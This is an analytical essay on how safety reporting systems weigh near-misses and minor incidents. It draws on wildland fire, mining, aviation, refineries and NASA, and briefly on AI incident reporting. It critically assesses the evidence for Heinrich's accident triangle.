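# Weighting minor incidents and near-misses in safety reporting, from wildland fire to AI development

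## What a near-miss is and what a severity rating measures

A safety reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, from the people who saw them, so that an organisation can deal with the cause before it hurts someone. Airlines, hospitals, railways, nuclear plants and wildland fire agencies run such systems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries to see what AI incident reporting might borrow from them. Most reported incidents did little damage. In one hospital study Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

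The people who run such a system therefore spend most of their time on events that did little or no harm, and have to pick out the few that point to something that could kill someone. Their choice depends on terms that fields define differently and on a severity rating that can measure either of two separate things.

### The terms, and a falling tree

In a hypothetical case, a crew of eight is digging out embers on a burnt hillside. The crew boss calls a water break and everyone walks over to the truck. A minute later, a dead tree with burnt-through roots falls where they had been digging. Nobody had noticed it leaning. It hits no one and breaks nothing, and the crew goes back to work after the break.

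| Term | Meaning | On the hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can cause harm, whether or not any event has yet occurred | Dead trees with burnt roots, standing over ground where people work |
| Barrier | Anything that stops a hazard from becoming harm | A check of the trees before work, a lookout, a taped-off zone (this crew had none of them) |
| Precursor | An event or condition that forms part of a known or plausible path to a serious accident | Starting work without the check; digging within reach of the tree |
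| Near-miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not, or caused far less than it could have | The tree lands on empty ground |
| Accident | An event that did harm | The tree lands a minute earlier, on the crew |
| Incident | A near-miss or an accident | Either of the last two |

There is little dispute about what a hazard is. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets common standards for US fire agencies, defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that can cause injury, illness, death or damage. A hazard can outlast the event that revealed it, which is the reason to record the event. The fallen tree is now harmless, but the rest of the burnt stand is as dangerous as it was at two o'clock.

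"Near-miss" is less clearly defined. The "Red Book", the operating standards for US federal wildland fire agencies that the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) released in May 2026, limits the term to events that could have caused injury or damage "but did not". Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, allow for "few, if any, consequences". If a branch had bruised someone's shoulder, the Red Book would call that an accident, while Nana and colleagues would call it a near-miss. The wider definition is more useful, because people can learn the same thing about the trees from a bruise as from a clean miss. The US fire service widened the definition further in 2018. According to IAFC's *But Was That a Direct Hit*, its Firefighter Near Miss Reporting System now accepts conditions as well as events, so a leaning tree that has not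 yet fallen would qualify. In Britain, HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from the national workplace safety regulator, would class the leaning tree separately as an "undesired circumstance". HSE also uses "incident" only for events without injury, whereas Wei and Heim use it for harmful and harmless events alike. Readers should therefore check what each system counts before comparing their figures.

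The NWCG glossary has a different problem, which is that its definition of a near-miss groups working safeguards with luck. It defines a near-miss as a potential accident that did not occur "through prevention, education, hazard reduction, or luck". If a lookout had seen the tree lean and shouted, a barrier would have worked. On the invented hillside, the crew avoided the tree only because of when they took a water break. Both cases count as near-misses and could have killed the same people, but when only luck prevented the accident, nothing is in place to protect the next crew. A useful report therefore specifies whether a barrier or luck prevented the accident.

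Precursor is the broadest of these words. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The Academy's note on definitions describes a near-miss as a particularly severe precursor, because it is only one event short of an accident. If a crew starts work without checking the trees and none falls that day, that is a precursor but not a near-miss. Some regulators define precursor more narrowly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the word for events above a set level of severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

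Wei and Heim arrange much the same ideas in stages for AI systems. A hazard is a flaw in the system. A "situation" arises once the flaw meets the outside world, and it then leads to a near-miss or to harm. In the forest example, the situation begins when the crew starts digging under the tree.

### Actual and potential severity

Actual severity is the harm an event did. Potential severity is the worst harm it could credibly have done in slightly different circumstances. HSE grades consequences as fatal, major, serious, minor or damage only. The tree did no damage, so its actual severity is below even "damage only". Its potential severity is fatal, because it could have killed someone, perhaps several people, if the timing had differed by the one minute that thirst accounted for.

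A rating of actual severity reflects both the danger of the situation and luck, and in a single event luck can have far more influence than danger. HSE says that "pure luck" often determines whether a bad set of conditions leads to a near-miss or an accident. It tells employers to base the depth of an investigation on the potential consequences and the likelihood of recurrence, not just on the injury.

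The Red Book mostly classifies events by the harm done. An event is a serious accident if it involves, among other things, a death, three or more people admitted to hospital, an amputation, the loss of an eye, or property damage of $500,000 or more. National officials then decide what kind of review follows. For a near-miss, local or geographic-area managers decide. If the crew boss had called the break two minutes later, national officials would have chosen the review for the same falling tree. A senior safety official can still judge that any incident warrants the full procedure, and higher management can step in. The book classifies entrapments by the situation instead. An entrapment occurs when fire catches people in a life-threatening position without a workable escape route, and it must be reported to the national coordination centre immediately, even if nobody is hurt. This rule doesn't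 cover falling trees. The NWCG glossary term "incident with potential" would fit the near-miss with the tree, since it means a near accident that would have caused a serious injury or death, but the Red Book's table of reviews doesn't include it.

Actual severity has the advantage that people can check it. There is little to dispute about whether someone died or was admitted to hospital, and legal reporting duties rely on that. Under rules repeated in the Red Book, agencies must tell the US workplace safety regulator about a death on the job within eight hours and about a hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24. Potential severity is a judgement, so someone with a reason to play an event down can understate it, and someone else can exaggerate it by imagining how a trivial injury could have been a death. The words "credibly" and "slightly" in the definition are there to prevent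 that, and scoring methods exist largely to help people apply those words consistently. Potential severity also leaves out how often the event is likely to happen. HSE treats risk as severity and likelihood combined, so a hillside with several hundred dead trees poses more risk than a single dead tree, even though one tree is enough to kill someone.

### From the hillside to someone who can act

A report of the tree has to pass through six steps to do any good: notice, report, rate, combine with others, escalate, share.

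Somebody must first notice the near-miss, which means recognising the crash as a warning rather than just another noise on a fire. The National Academy of Engineering asks organisations to identify possible threats before they occur, and a crew that has been told about burnt roots is more likely to turn round and look. Somebody must then report the near-miss. This ought to be easier than reporting an injury, since there is no casualty and no lawsuit. In HSE's example, a worker will readily admit to turning the wrong valve because all the valves look the same, but if a colleague has been scalded, the worker will claim not to know how it happened.

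Next, a supervisor or safety officer rates the event. An analyst compares it with other reports and might find that three more trees came down near crews that month, all in stands that had burnt the week before. Escalation means passing the matter to people with authority to investigate, stop the activity or notify outsiders, such as a fire manager who could keep crews out of burnt stands until someone has felled the worst trees. Sharing means telling crews on other fires what was learned, for which the Red Book offers a one-page format called Rapid Lesson Sharing. These steps can happen in a different order, and an event that could have killed someone should reach the fire manager that afternoon, even if the analyst has not yet compared it with other reports.

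Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther describe much the same sequence in *Flirting with Disaster* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2005). Their last step is to track the corrective action until someone has completed it. Without that step, the others produce only records. Wei and Heim wrote in 2025 that the cycle of investigation, analysis and correction that should follow a report was not yet mature in AI.

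### Three ways a minor record understates a serious hazard

**The event never gets reported.** Phimister and colleagues point out that often only one or two people see a precursor. Reporting is therefore partly voluntary even where a rule requires it. The crew boss who skipped the tree check has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim name fear of identification and reprisal as a primary reason people do not report, and note that this fear persists even in anonymous systems.

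**Someone reports the event, and the system rates it by its outcome.** A clerk closes the form marked "no injury, no damage". Some scales build this in. NASA ranks mishaps from Type A down to Type D and puts "close calls" below them all, according to *We almost did have a really terrible day*, Space.com's account of the agency's Starliner investigation. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost manoeuvrability in 2024 as it brought two astronauts to the space station. The crew regained control and nobody was injured. NASA gave the flight its highest classification only in February 2026, saying that this "recognizes there was potential for a significant mishap", in a statement reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. The rating did not rest on potential severity alone, because NASA also cited the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial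 damage, and $2 million of damage is enough for Type A. The harmless outcome was also not the only thing that had kept the rating down. FOX 35 Orlando reported that NASA's administrator said the agency should have made the designation earlier and acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track.

**The system rates each event fairly and never connects it with similar ones.** HSE advises that a run of similar events may deserve an investigation even when no single one does. The fatal midair collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 followed many such events. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reported that investigators counted 15,214 occasions on which aircraft had come close to each other, 85 of them serious, and said that reviews of such near-collisions were done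 case by case. The events shared a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the probable cause included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failing to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data. Such patterns look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also reported that the FAA had not acted on recommendations from local air traffic controllers, which is a failure to escalate. The Army had no flight data monitoring for helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in reporting systems, so some of its close encounters may never have been recorded.

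People can connect events and still draw the wrong conclusion. NASA managers knew that foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before the loss of *Columbia*. Phimister and colleagues describe how the shuttle came to seem more robust than it was because repeated precursors had not led to an accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this drift the normalisation of deviance.

The three failures look alike to a manager because each leaves a record with nothing alarming in it, but they need different repairs. A better scoring form doesn't help with a tree that nobody reported, and a campaign for more reports doesn't help if the system will mark them all "no injury". When the failure is a bad rating or a missed connection, the original reports are still on file, so someone can re-rate a sample or search for a common hazard. Finding unreported events takes a second source, such as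 radar tracks or a walk along the fireline.

### The cost of weighting everything heavily

Organizations have to choose which minor events to investigate fully. HSE writes that the value of investigating each adverse event is the same, but on the same page it tells employers to choose which events to investigate and how deeply. At one analyst-day each, the 15,214 close encounters near Washington would take one person more than sixty years to investigate, and only 85 of them, about 1 in 180, were serious.

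The National Academy of Engineering describes a trade-off in setting the threshold for reporting. If the threshold is too high or too precisely defined, the system misses events that matter, especially kinds that nobody anticipated. If it is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the system, especially when every report requires substantial analysis or corrective action, and people may come to see the system as worthless. Ratings of potential severity can be inflated in the same way. Nearly everything on a fireline could kill someone under some circumstances, and if every rolling rock and dropped saw gets the top rating, the rating no longer distinguishes the tree from the rest. Anyone who believes in the accident triangle, the claim that serious, minor and no-injury events occur in a steady ratio, may still feel obliged to pursue them all.

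Some organisations define what to report narrowly, and others define it broadly. Phimister and colleagues contrast the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the US Veterans Administration. The Commission uses a narrow definition of a precursor and supplements it with other channels, such as reporting programmes run by the plants themselves. The Veterans Administration's patient safety system accepts any safety-related event and even ideas for improvement, and so risks receiving too many reports to handle. The broad approach is better where the technology is new because, as the Academy notes, it may then be impossible to define precisely what to report. It works only if accepting a report doesn't oblige anyone to investigate it, so that someone can screen the reports quickly and choose a few for analysts to study. The screener will sometimes close the wrong report, and later analysts can find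 the mistake only if they can search the closed reports.

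## Whether minor incidents predict serious ones

Managers who pursue every minor event because of the accident triangle expect that reducing minor events will also reduce serious ones. Companies have built entire safety programmes on this reasoning. Parts of it are well supported, but not the part that would justify weighting all minor events equally.

### Heinrich's ratio and Bird's ratio

H. W. Heinrich published the first ratio in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He wrote that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) traces the figures to incident data from an insurance company. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) puts the sample at about 50,000 incidents. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work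 and life*, Heinrich worked with around 1,500 organisations.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because nobody has his files. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes failed attempts to find them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he and his co-author had to rely entirely on the earlier editions. So we can't tell how Heinrich gathered his cases, how good the records were or how he sorted them. Rebbitt adds that Heinrich's definitions of "major" and "minor" are unclear. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also complained that Heinrich revised the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

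In the late 1960s, Frank Bird proposed a second ratio of 600 events with no injury or damage to 30 with property damage, 10 minor injuries and 1 major injury. By the usual account, Bird worked for an insurer and drew on about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, but took the figure of 600 from interviews with workers. If so, that figure depends on what the workers remembered and chose to mention. Rebbitt writes that Bird's underlying research, like Heinrich's, is not available for review.

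### Three claims in one triangle

People who cite the triangle may mean only that minor events are more common than serious ones. They may instead mean that the ratio is fixed, so that a manager can predict the number of major injuries from the number of minor ones. Or they may mean that minor and serious events share causes, so that preventing the minor ones prevents the serious ones. This last claim, the common-cause hypothesis, matters most for deciding which reports to investigate, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

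Almost no one disputes that minor events are more common than serious ones, but the shape of the triangle in a company's records depends on what people must report. The US mining records that Yorio and Moore used contain 22,140 events without injury and 99,643 injuries that led to lost workdays. Mines surely have more near-misses than that, but the law requires them to report only a few kinds.

Studies do not support a fixed ratio of minor to serious incidents. Rebbitt lists a 1972 study of 50 plants belonging to one multinational, which found 19 minor injuries per major one, while Heinrich had 29 and Bird had 10. British figures from the 1990s show 48 non-injury events per reportable injury in food manufacturing and 3,569 in construction. The ratio also changes over time, with British labour force surveys giving 12 lesser injuries for each major one in 1990 and 20 five years later. Some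 of this variation must come from differing definitions, but that is itself a reason not to apply a ratio from one place to another.

Injury rates have also fallen faster than death rates. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) reports that the US rate of non-fatal recordable injuries (broadly, those needing more than first aid) fell 51% over fifteen years, while the fatality rate fell 25.5%. If the ratio of injuries to deaths were fixed, both rates would have fallen by the same percentage. The gap is weaker evidence against common causes, because employers may have become worse at recording injuries, which would lower the injury rate without reducing the danger. Rebbitt cites researchers who blame poor reporting for the gap.

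### How injuries can fall while deaths don't

A site can cut its minor injuries sharply and barely affect its serious ones, even if its records are honest, because the two can come from different hazards. At a hypothetical site, lifting boxes hurts many people slightly, while forklift traffic hurts fewer people but hurts some of them badly.

| | Minor injuries | Serious injuries | Minor per serious |
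|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Hazard B | 100 | 9 | 11 |
| Whole site | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Whole site after halving A | 550 | 9.5 | 58 |
| Whole site after halving B | 950 | 5.5 | 173 |

Halving hazard A cuts minor injuries by 45% and serious ones by 5%, while halving hazard B cuts minor injuries by 5% and serious ones by 45%. A manager whose bonus depends on the total injury count will work on hazard A, because minor injuries are more common and so that lowers the total more.

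The site's ratio could stay at 100 to 1 for years if the mix of work stayed the same, and it could seem like a fixed law, but it still wouldn't correctly predict the effect of an intervention. Halving one hazard cuts the site's minor and serious injuries by the same percentage only if that hazard's own ratio equals the site's, and neither hazard here comes close. Minor and serious injuries can still share causes within each hazard. The same forklift traffic, for example, produces both bruises and crushed legs. But if the site treats all 1,000 minor injuries alike, it misses the most useful information about them, which is that forklifts cause 81 times as many serious injuries per minor injury as lifting does.

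The best-known real case is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, names Texas City among several disasters and writes that in virtually every case the recordable injury rate had been low or improving for years beforehand. An independent panel commissioned by BP and led by James Baker reported in January 2007 that the company had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained.

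The injury rate at a refinery mostly reflects falls, cuts and strains. An overfilled tower does not affect that rate unless someone is hurt. BP could therefore have succeeded in reducing the injuries its managers counted and still have learned almost nothing about the towers. The Texas City explosion is strong evidence against using a total injury rate to measure catastrophic risk, but not against treating small leaks and earlier overfills as warnings of larger ones.

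### What the mine records show

The largest test of the triangle comes from Yorio and Moore at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). They combined two databases from the federal mine safety regulator, covering 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations, and about a fifth were coal mines. They tested whether a mine's minor events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Any year in which a mine had at least one death counted as a single fatal year, however many people died, so that one disaster could not dominate the results. There were 668 such years across all the mines.

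Their basic model is a logistic regression:

logit(P[death at mine *i* in year *t*]) = B₀ + B₁ × (number of events at mine *i* in year *t* − 1)

The result is an odds ratio, the factor by which one more event multiplies the odds of a death the following year. A value of 1 means no association. Deaths are rare enough here that the odds nearly equal the probability. Yorio and Moore first ran the model separately for each level of severity. They then put all four levels into one model and added the logarithm of hours worked, because a mine with more workers will have more of every kind of event.

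| Event in the previous year | Number on record | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio allowing for hours and other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

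When analysed separately, every kind of event predicts a later death, but much of that link comes from the mine's size. In the combined model, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a death by about 70%, more than an extra permanently disabling injury does. Ordinary injuries, which make up 86% of the non-fatal events on record, do not detectably predict deaths once the model adjusts for hours and the other events. Yorio and Moore warn that this adjustment may go too far, because a mine's size also drives its minor events. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), which retells the study for the mining industry, treats the separate and combined estimates as upper and lower bounds. On that reading, one more near-miss raises the odds of a death by between 2% and 8%.

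Near-misses kept their association with later deaths when ordinary injuries lost theirs, which can be explained by what the regulator counts as a reportable event. Mines must report unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than half an hour, explosions of gas or dust, floods, hoist failures and workers trapped for 30 minutes or longer, but not minor events such as a dropped hammer. About three-quarters of the near-misses were falls of the roof or the working face, and Yorio and Moore remark that these could easily have killed someone. The regulator had therefore already selected events with high potential severity before anyone ran the model. The result is good evidence for tracking near-misses of that sort, but it provides very little evidence about stumbles and scratches.

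A high near-miss count may also predict deaths partly because it identifies underground mines, which could be deadlier for other reasons. A sand and gravel pit, for example, has no roof to fall, and the combined model has no term for the type of mine. The raw rates fit either explanation. Per 200,000 hours worked, mines that had a death had nearly seven times as many near-misses the year before as mines that did not, but only about twice as many injuries with lost days.

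Yorio and Moore found a clearer triangle when they sorted mines by total days lost instead. Compared with mines that lost no days, those that lost more than 100 had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.69 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost between 17 and 100 days had 1.75 times the odds after the same adjustment, and those that lost fewer than 17 were no different. NIOSH's *The "Safety Triangle"* (2018), an interview with Yorio, describes the triangle as real for some definitions of severity and not for others. However, Yorio and Moore tried various cut-off points and kept those that marked clear differences in effect, which tends to make patterns look cleaner than they are. Days lost also measure actual severity, and a mine where people are off work for months is plainly more dangerous than one where nobody is. The result therefore helps little with a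 near-miss in which nobody lost a day.

Both papers equate about 83 near-misses with one permanently disabling injury in their effect on the chance of a death. That figure is not a sound weight. It appears to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply rather than add. Using the papers' numbers, it takes about 25 near-misses to multiply the odds of a death by 6.63, and about 16 to match a disabling injury in the combined model.

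A bigger difficulty is that even if minor injuries predict serious ones, reducing the minor ones may not prevent the serious ones. Moore and colleagues write that efforts to reduce near-misses and minor injuries should be expected to reduce deaths even if the causes differ, perhaps because such efforts improve a mine's leadership and culture. That is plausible, but the study didn't follow any such effort. Its odds ratios mix comparisons between different mines with comparisons between one mine's good and bad years, and only the second kind comes close to showing what happens when a manager reduces minor incidents. In the invented example, a second site with twice the boxes and twice the forklifts would have twice as many minor and serious injuries. Minor injuries would predict serious ones perfectly across the two sites, but halving the lifting injuries would prevent almost none of the serious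 ones.

### Minor injuries that could have killed someone

Krause and his colleagues instead read individual accounts of injuries and near-misses and judged which could have been much worse. Seven multinationals sponsored the work, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BHP Billiton. Martin and Black appear to describe the same study, since they also had seven companies, with detailed data from six. The two publications should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

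The researchers collected 1,028 accounts and asked whether each event had serious injury and fatality (SIF) potential, meaning that it could reasonably and realistically kill or seriously injure someone if repeated. Raters using a set decision procedure agreed more than 90% of the time. They found SIF potential in 21% of cases on average, and Krause correspondingly reports that about 80% of non-serious injuries had low potential. The share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular site. Martin and Black are unclear about the denominator, because they give the 21% as a share of all reported cases but the range as a share of non-serious injuries only.

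Their clearest example compares two workers who each break a foot, one by stepping on a rock in the car park and the other when a forklift drives over it. The injury log required by US law records both injuries identically, although only the second worker would have been killed if they had been in a slightly different position.

Martin and Black argue that serious and minor events have different causes. They compared 55 events that were serious, or could have been, with 35 that could not have been. Failures in life-saving programmes, such as rules for working at height or isolating machinery, accounted for 42% of the first group and none of the second. "Human factors" unconnected with those rules accounted for 11% of the first group and 74% of the second. These differences are large, but part of them results from how the categories are defined. Companies write life-saving rules for hazards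 that can kill, so the rules seldom apply to tasks that cause minor injuries, such as straining a back while lifting a box.

The same problem affects their statistical analysis of 457 cases. Of 126 injuries linked to mobile equipment, watercraft, suspended loads or heights, 114 had been serious or could have been. A rater who reads that someone fell from a height will probably judge the fall potentially fatal, and the analysis will then show an association between falls from height and SIF potential. A decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of questions, classified 78% correctly. That is a modest gain over the 70% a rater would have got right by putting every case in the high-potential group.

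The study also left out explosions and other process accidents that kill several people at once. Krause uses Texas City to show why companies need the new approach, but neither his percentages nor Martin and Black's cover an event like it.

Several of the people cited here have a commercial interest in this research. Krause wrote for BST, a safety consultancy whose clients had asked for the research, and ISHN's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities* lists BST and Mercer ORC Networks as supporters of the project. Canadian Occupational Safety's *SIF prevention drawing executive interest* identifies Martin as a senior vice-president of Dekra Insight, another safety consultancy. The same article applies the 21% to all incidents reported in the United States, which a sample from a handful of multinationals cannot support. Manuele and Rebbitt also run consultancies. These interests don't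 make their findings wrong, and people sold programmes based on the old triangle too. But firms that offer to find the events that kill people benefit from the conclusion that injury logs miss them, so it would be better to have that conclusion from an independent source.

Researchers with a construction industry alliance used a stricter design in *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024), published in an American Society of Civil Engineers journal. They assembled 38 incidents: 13 serious or fatal injuries, 12 near-misses that could have caused such injuries, and 13 minor injuries. Safety experts who did not know the outcomes judged whether each of seven factors was present. The work plan was missing, inadequate or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. A direct control, meaning a safeguard that still works when someone makes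 a mistake, was missing in all of the serious cases and 8% of the minor ones. The other five factors, including unfamiliarity with the task and growing used to risk, showed no significant difference.

Hiding the outcomes was an improvement, since people who know that someone died tend to find more fault with the events that led to the death. But the definitions partly determine the result. A case counted as potentially serious only if it had no direct control and involved more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly what a 75-kilogram worker gains in a two-metre fall. Minor injuries had to involve less than 500 joules, and the researchers note that a trip on uneven ground rarely has a specific physical safeguard that someone could have left out.

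Comparing thirteen cases with thirteen can reveal only very large differences. Experts found poor hazard recognition in 92% of serious cases and 54% of minor ones, and even that gap was not statistically significant. So it is premature to conclude that human factors do not distinguish serious injuries from minor ones. Serious injuries and potentially serious near-misses did not differ on any factor, but with so few cases, this is weak evidence that there is no difference. It would be the most useful finding if it held, because a company could then learn from near-misses instead of waiting for deaths.

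### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the triangle can accept nearly all of this. They may say that minor events predict serious ones within a single site and type of hazard, so near-collisions with forklifts predict forklift deaths, but nobody should expect cut fingers to predict refinery explosions. Rebbitt has a similar view about sites, though not about hazards. He rejects universal ratios and suggests that each company track its own. He also quotes Paul Difford, a critic of Manuele, who doubts that reducing minor injuries reduces major ones in proportion. Difford thinks people have forgotten Heinrich's real advice, which was to look for common causes when investigating.

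The best evidence for this version is a 2015 study by Linda Bellamy of accidents in the Netherlands, which the construction researchers discuss. When she compared accidents involving the same type of hazard, every cause she identified in fatal accidents also appeared in non-fatal ones. She concluded that the two kinds "share the same causes but not in the same proportions". In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal accidents and 13% of non-fatal ones. Her non-fatal accidents were themselves serious, so the result doesn't cover minor injuries such as bruises. The study also suggests that some causes deserve more weight than others even within one type of hazard, so an analyst reviewing minor explosion reports should look first at those where the ventilation failed.

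The mine data support the "one site" half of the reply, at least in that a mine's record helps predict that mine's next year. They cannot test the "one hazard" half, because Moore and colleagues had too few deaths to run a meaningful analysis separately by cause. Roof falls, for example, killed fewer than 70 people in thirteen years across more than 27,000 mines. In the NIOSH interview, Yorio left the question of common causes to future research.

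Their breakdown of causes shows how much the hazard matters. The last column below combines this breakdown with the totals from the two papers, so its figures are approximate.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near-misses | Such injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (vehicles and conveyors) | 29% | 10% | 0.4% | 45 |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | under 0.3% | 80 |
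| Slip or fall | 10% | 25% | under 0.3% | 325 |
| Roof fall | 9% | 3% | 73% | 50 |
| Handling material | 1.3% at most | 34% | under 0.3% | over 3,000 |

Handling material closely matches hazard A. If deaths from each hazard fell in proportion to its injuries, halving material-handling injuries in mines would cut all injuries with lost or restricted days by 17% and all deaths by less than 1%. Halving haulage injuries would cut injuries with lost or restricted days by only 5%, but deaths by about 14%. A mine manager who can investigate either a strained back or a foot bruised by a loader should investigate the bruised foot, even if strained backs are three times as common.

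It makes sense to sort minor events by hazard before counting them, and to give more weight to those from hazards with a record of killing people. Industry data can supply that record even for a site that has had no deaths. New hazards have no such record, so somebody has to judge what each event could have done. The method also fails where minor events aren't recorded. Haulage was the leading cause of death in these mines, yet it accounted for only about 95 of the 22,140 recorded near-misses, because the regulator's list has no entry for a truck that almost runs someone over. A manager who relied on the near-miss file alone would focus mostly on roofs.

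## Getting minor events reported and reading the counts

Adding near-collisions with trucks to the mine regulator's list would not have been enough to get them reported. The driver knows most about a near-collision and has good reasons to say nothing. An organisation that wants the driver's account has to decide whether to require it, who will receive it, who will learn the driver's name and whether anyone may punish the driver. These decisions also affect what the counts mean, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the danger they met.

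### Choices in designing a reporting system

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or voluntary | Everyone has the same duty, so counts are easier to compare | People may describe events that nobody else saw, where no inspector could enforce a duty |
| Anonymous or confidential | Nobody can leak a name that nobody holds | An analyst can ask the reporter questions and pass on what happened next |
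| Run by the regulator or by a third party | The recipient can order a repair | Reporters don't have to confess to the body that can penalise them |
| Protection from punishment or none | Removes a strong reason to keep quiet | Leaves penalties available for reckless conduct |
| Feedback to the reporter or none | Reporters learn that their report led to something | Saves staff time and requires no contact details |

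The design of a reporting system depends on whether it exists for learning or for accountability. Wei and Heim write that systems with both aims are rare, because the two call for opposite designs. A regulator that fines people for what they report will soon receive few voluntary reports. An organisation that wants both may therefore need separate systems. The FAA has mandatory reporting rules and runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, such as dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians.

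People fail to report even serious events. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a Swedish analysis of 113 malpractice claims over a death or serious injury, in which medical officers had reported only 20% of the cases to the national health board. A duty to report is even harder to enforce when the event is a near-miss with one witness.

*How to improve your near miss reporting*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, suggests starting with anonymous reports and moving away from them as people see that nobody gets into trouble. It also warns that repeated interviews and meetings deter people from reporting, and recommends that one person collect all the details, ideally in one sitting.

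### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report

The best-known voluntary system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA funds. It grew out of a near-miss at United Airlines in October 1974. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, that incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December, but United had shared it only internally.

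The FAA launched a reporting programme in May 1975 and concluded that more people would report if NASA, which doesn't license or discipline pilots, received and analysed the raw reports. Linda Connell of ASRS told AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, that naming NASA as the recipient, rather than an unspecified third party, helped build trust.

A report passes through these steps:

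1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. NASA's analysts are themselves experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
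3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should deal with soon, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act.
4. Analysts merge several reports of one event into a single record. They assign every report a broad category but choose only some for full analysis.
5. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details, and then codes the record using a standard set of categories.
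6. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and deletes anything that could identify the people involved.
7. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

ASRS reports are therefore confidential while an analyst may still need to phone the reporter, and anonymous afterwards. The drawback is that once the strip is gone, NASA can't ask the reporter new questions or tell them what came of the report. Instead, NASA gives feedback to everyone at once, mainly through its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023.

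The other drawback is that NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem. It can only notify people who can act, and sometimes that is enough. After one notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative replied that the area met standards but that staff would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that no pilot would mistake the closed pavement for an active one. The airport agreed to this small change without anyone having to prove that a crash was likely.

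### The limits of the immunity

An ASRS report, which pilots often describe as a form of immunity, combines two protections that differ in scope. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the policy, bars the agency from using a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action, except in cases of crimes and accidents. NASA also withholds the reporter's identity from the FAA and, according to the circular, has never breached that confidentiality.

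The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from a controller. The agency can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
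- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip is the proof for the last condition. Air traffic controllers covered by a separate FAA programme fall outside this waiver.

The accident exclusion makes the protection depend on actual severity. Two pilots could make the same mistake on the same runway, and the one who happened to hit another aircraft would lose the waiver. That is defensible for a system meant to collect near-misses, since investigators will look into the accident anyway. Excluding deliberate violations probably does more harm. A crew that knowingly skips a check every day because nothing has ever gone wrong is drifting the same way NASA's shuttle managers did, and the waiver gives that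 crew no reason to report it.

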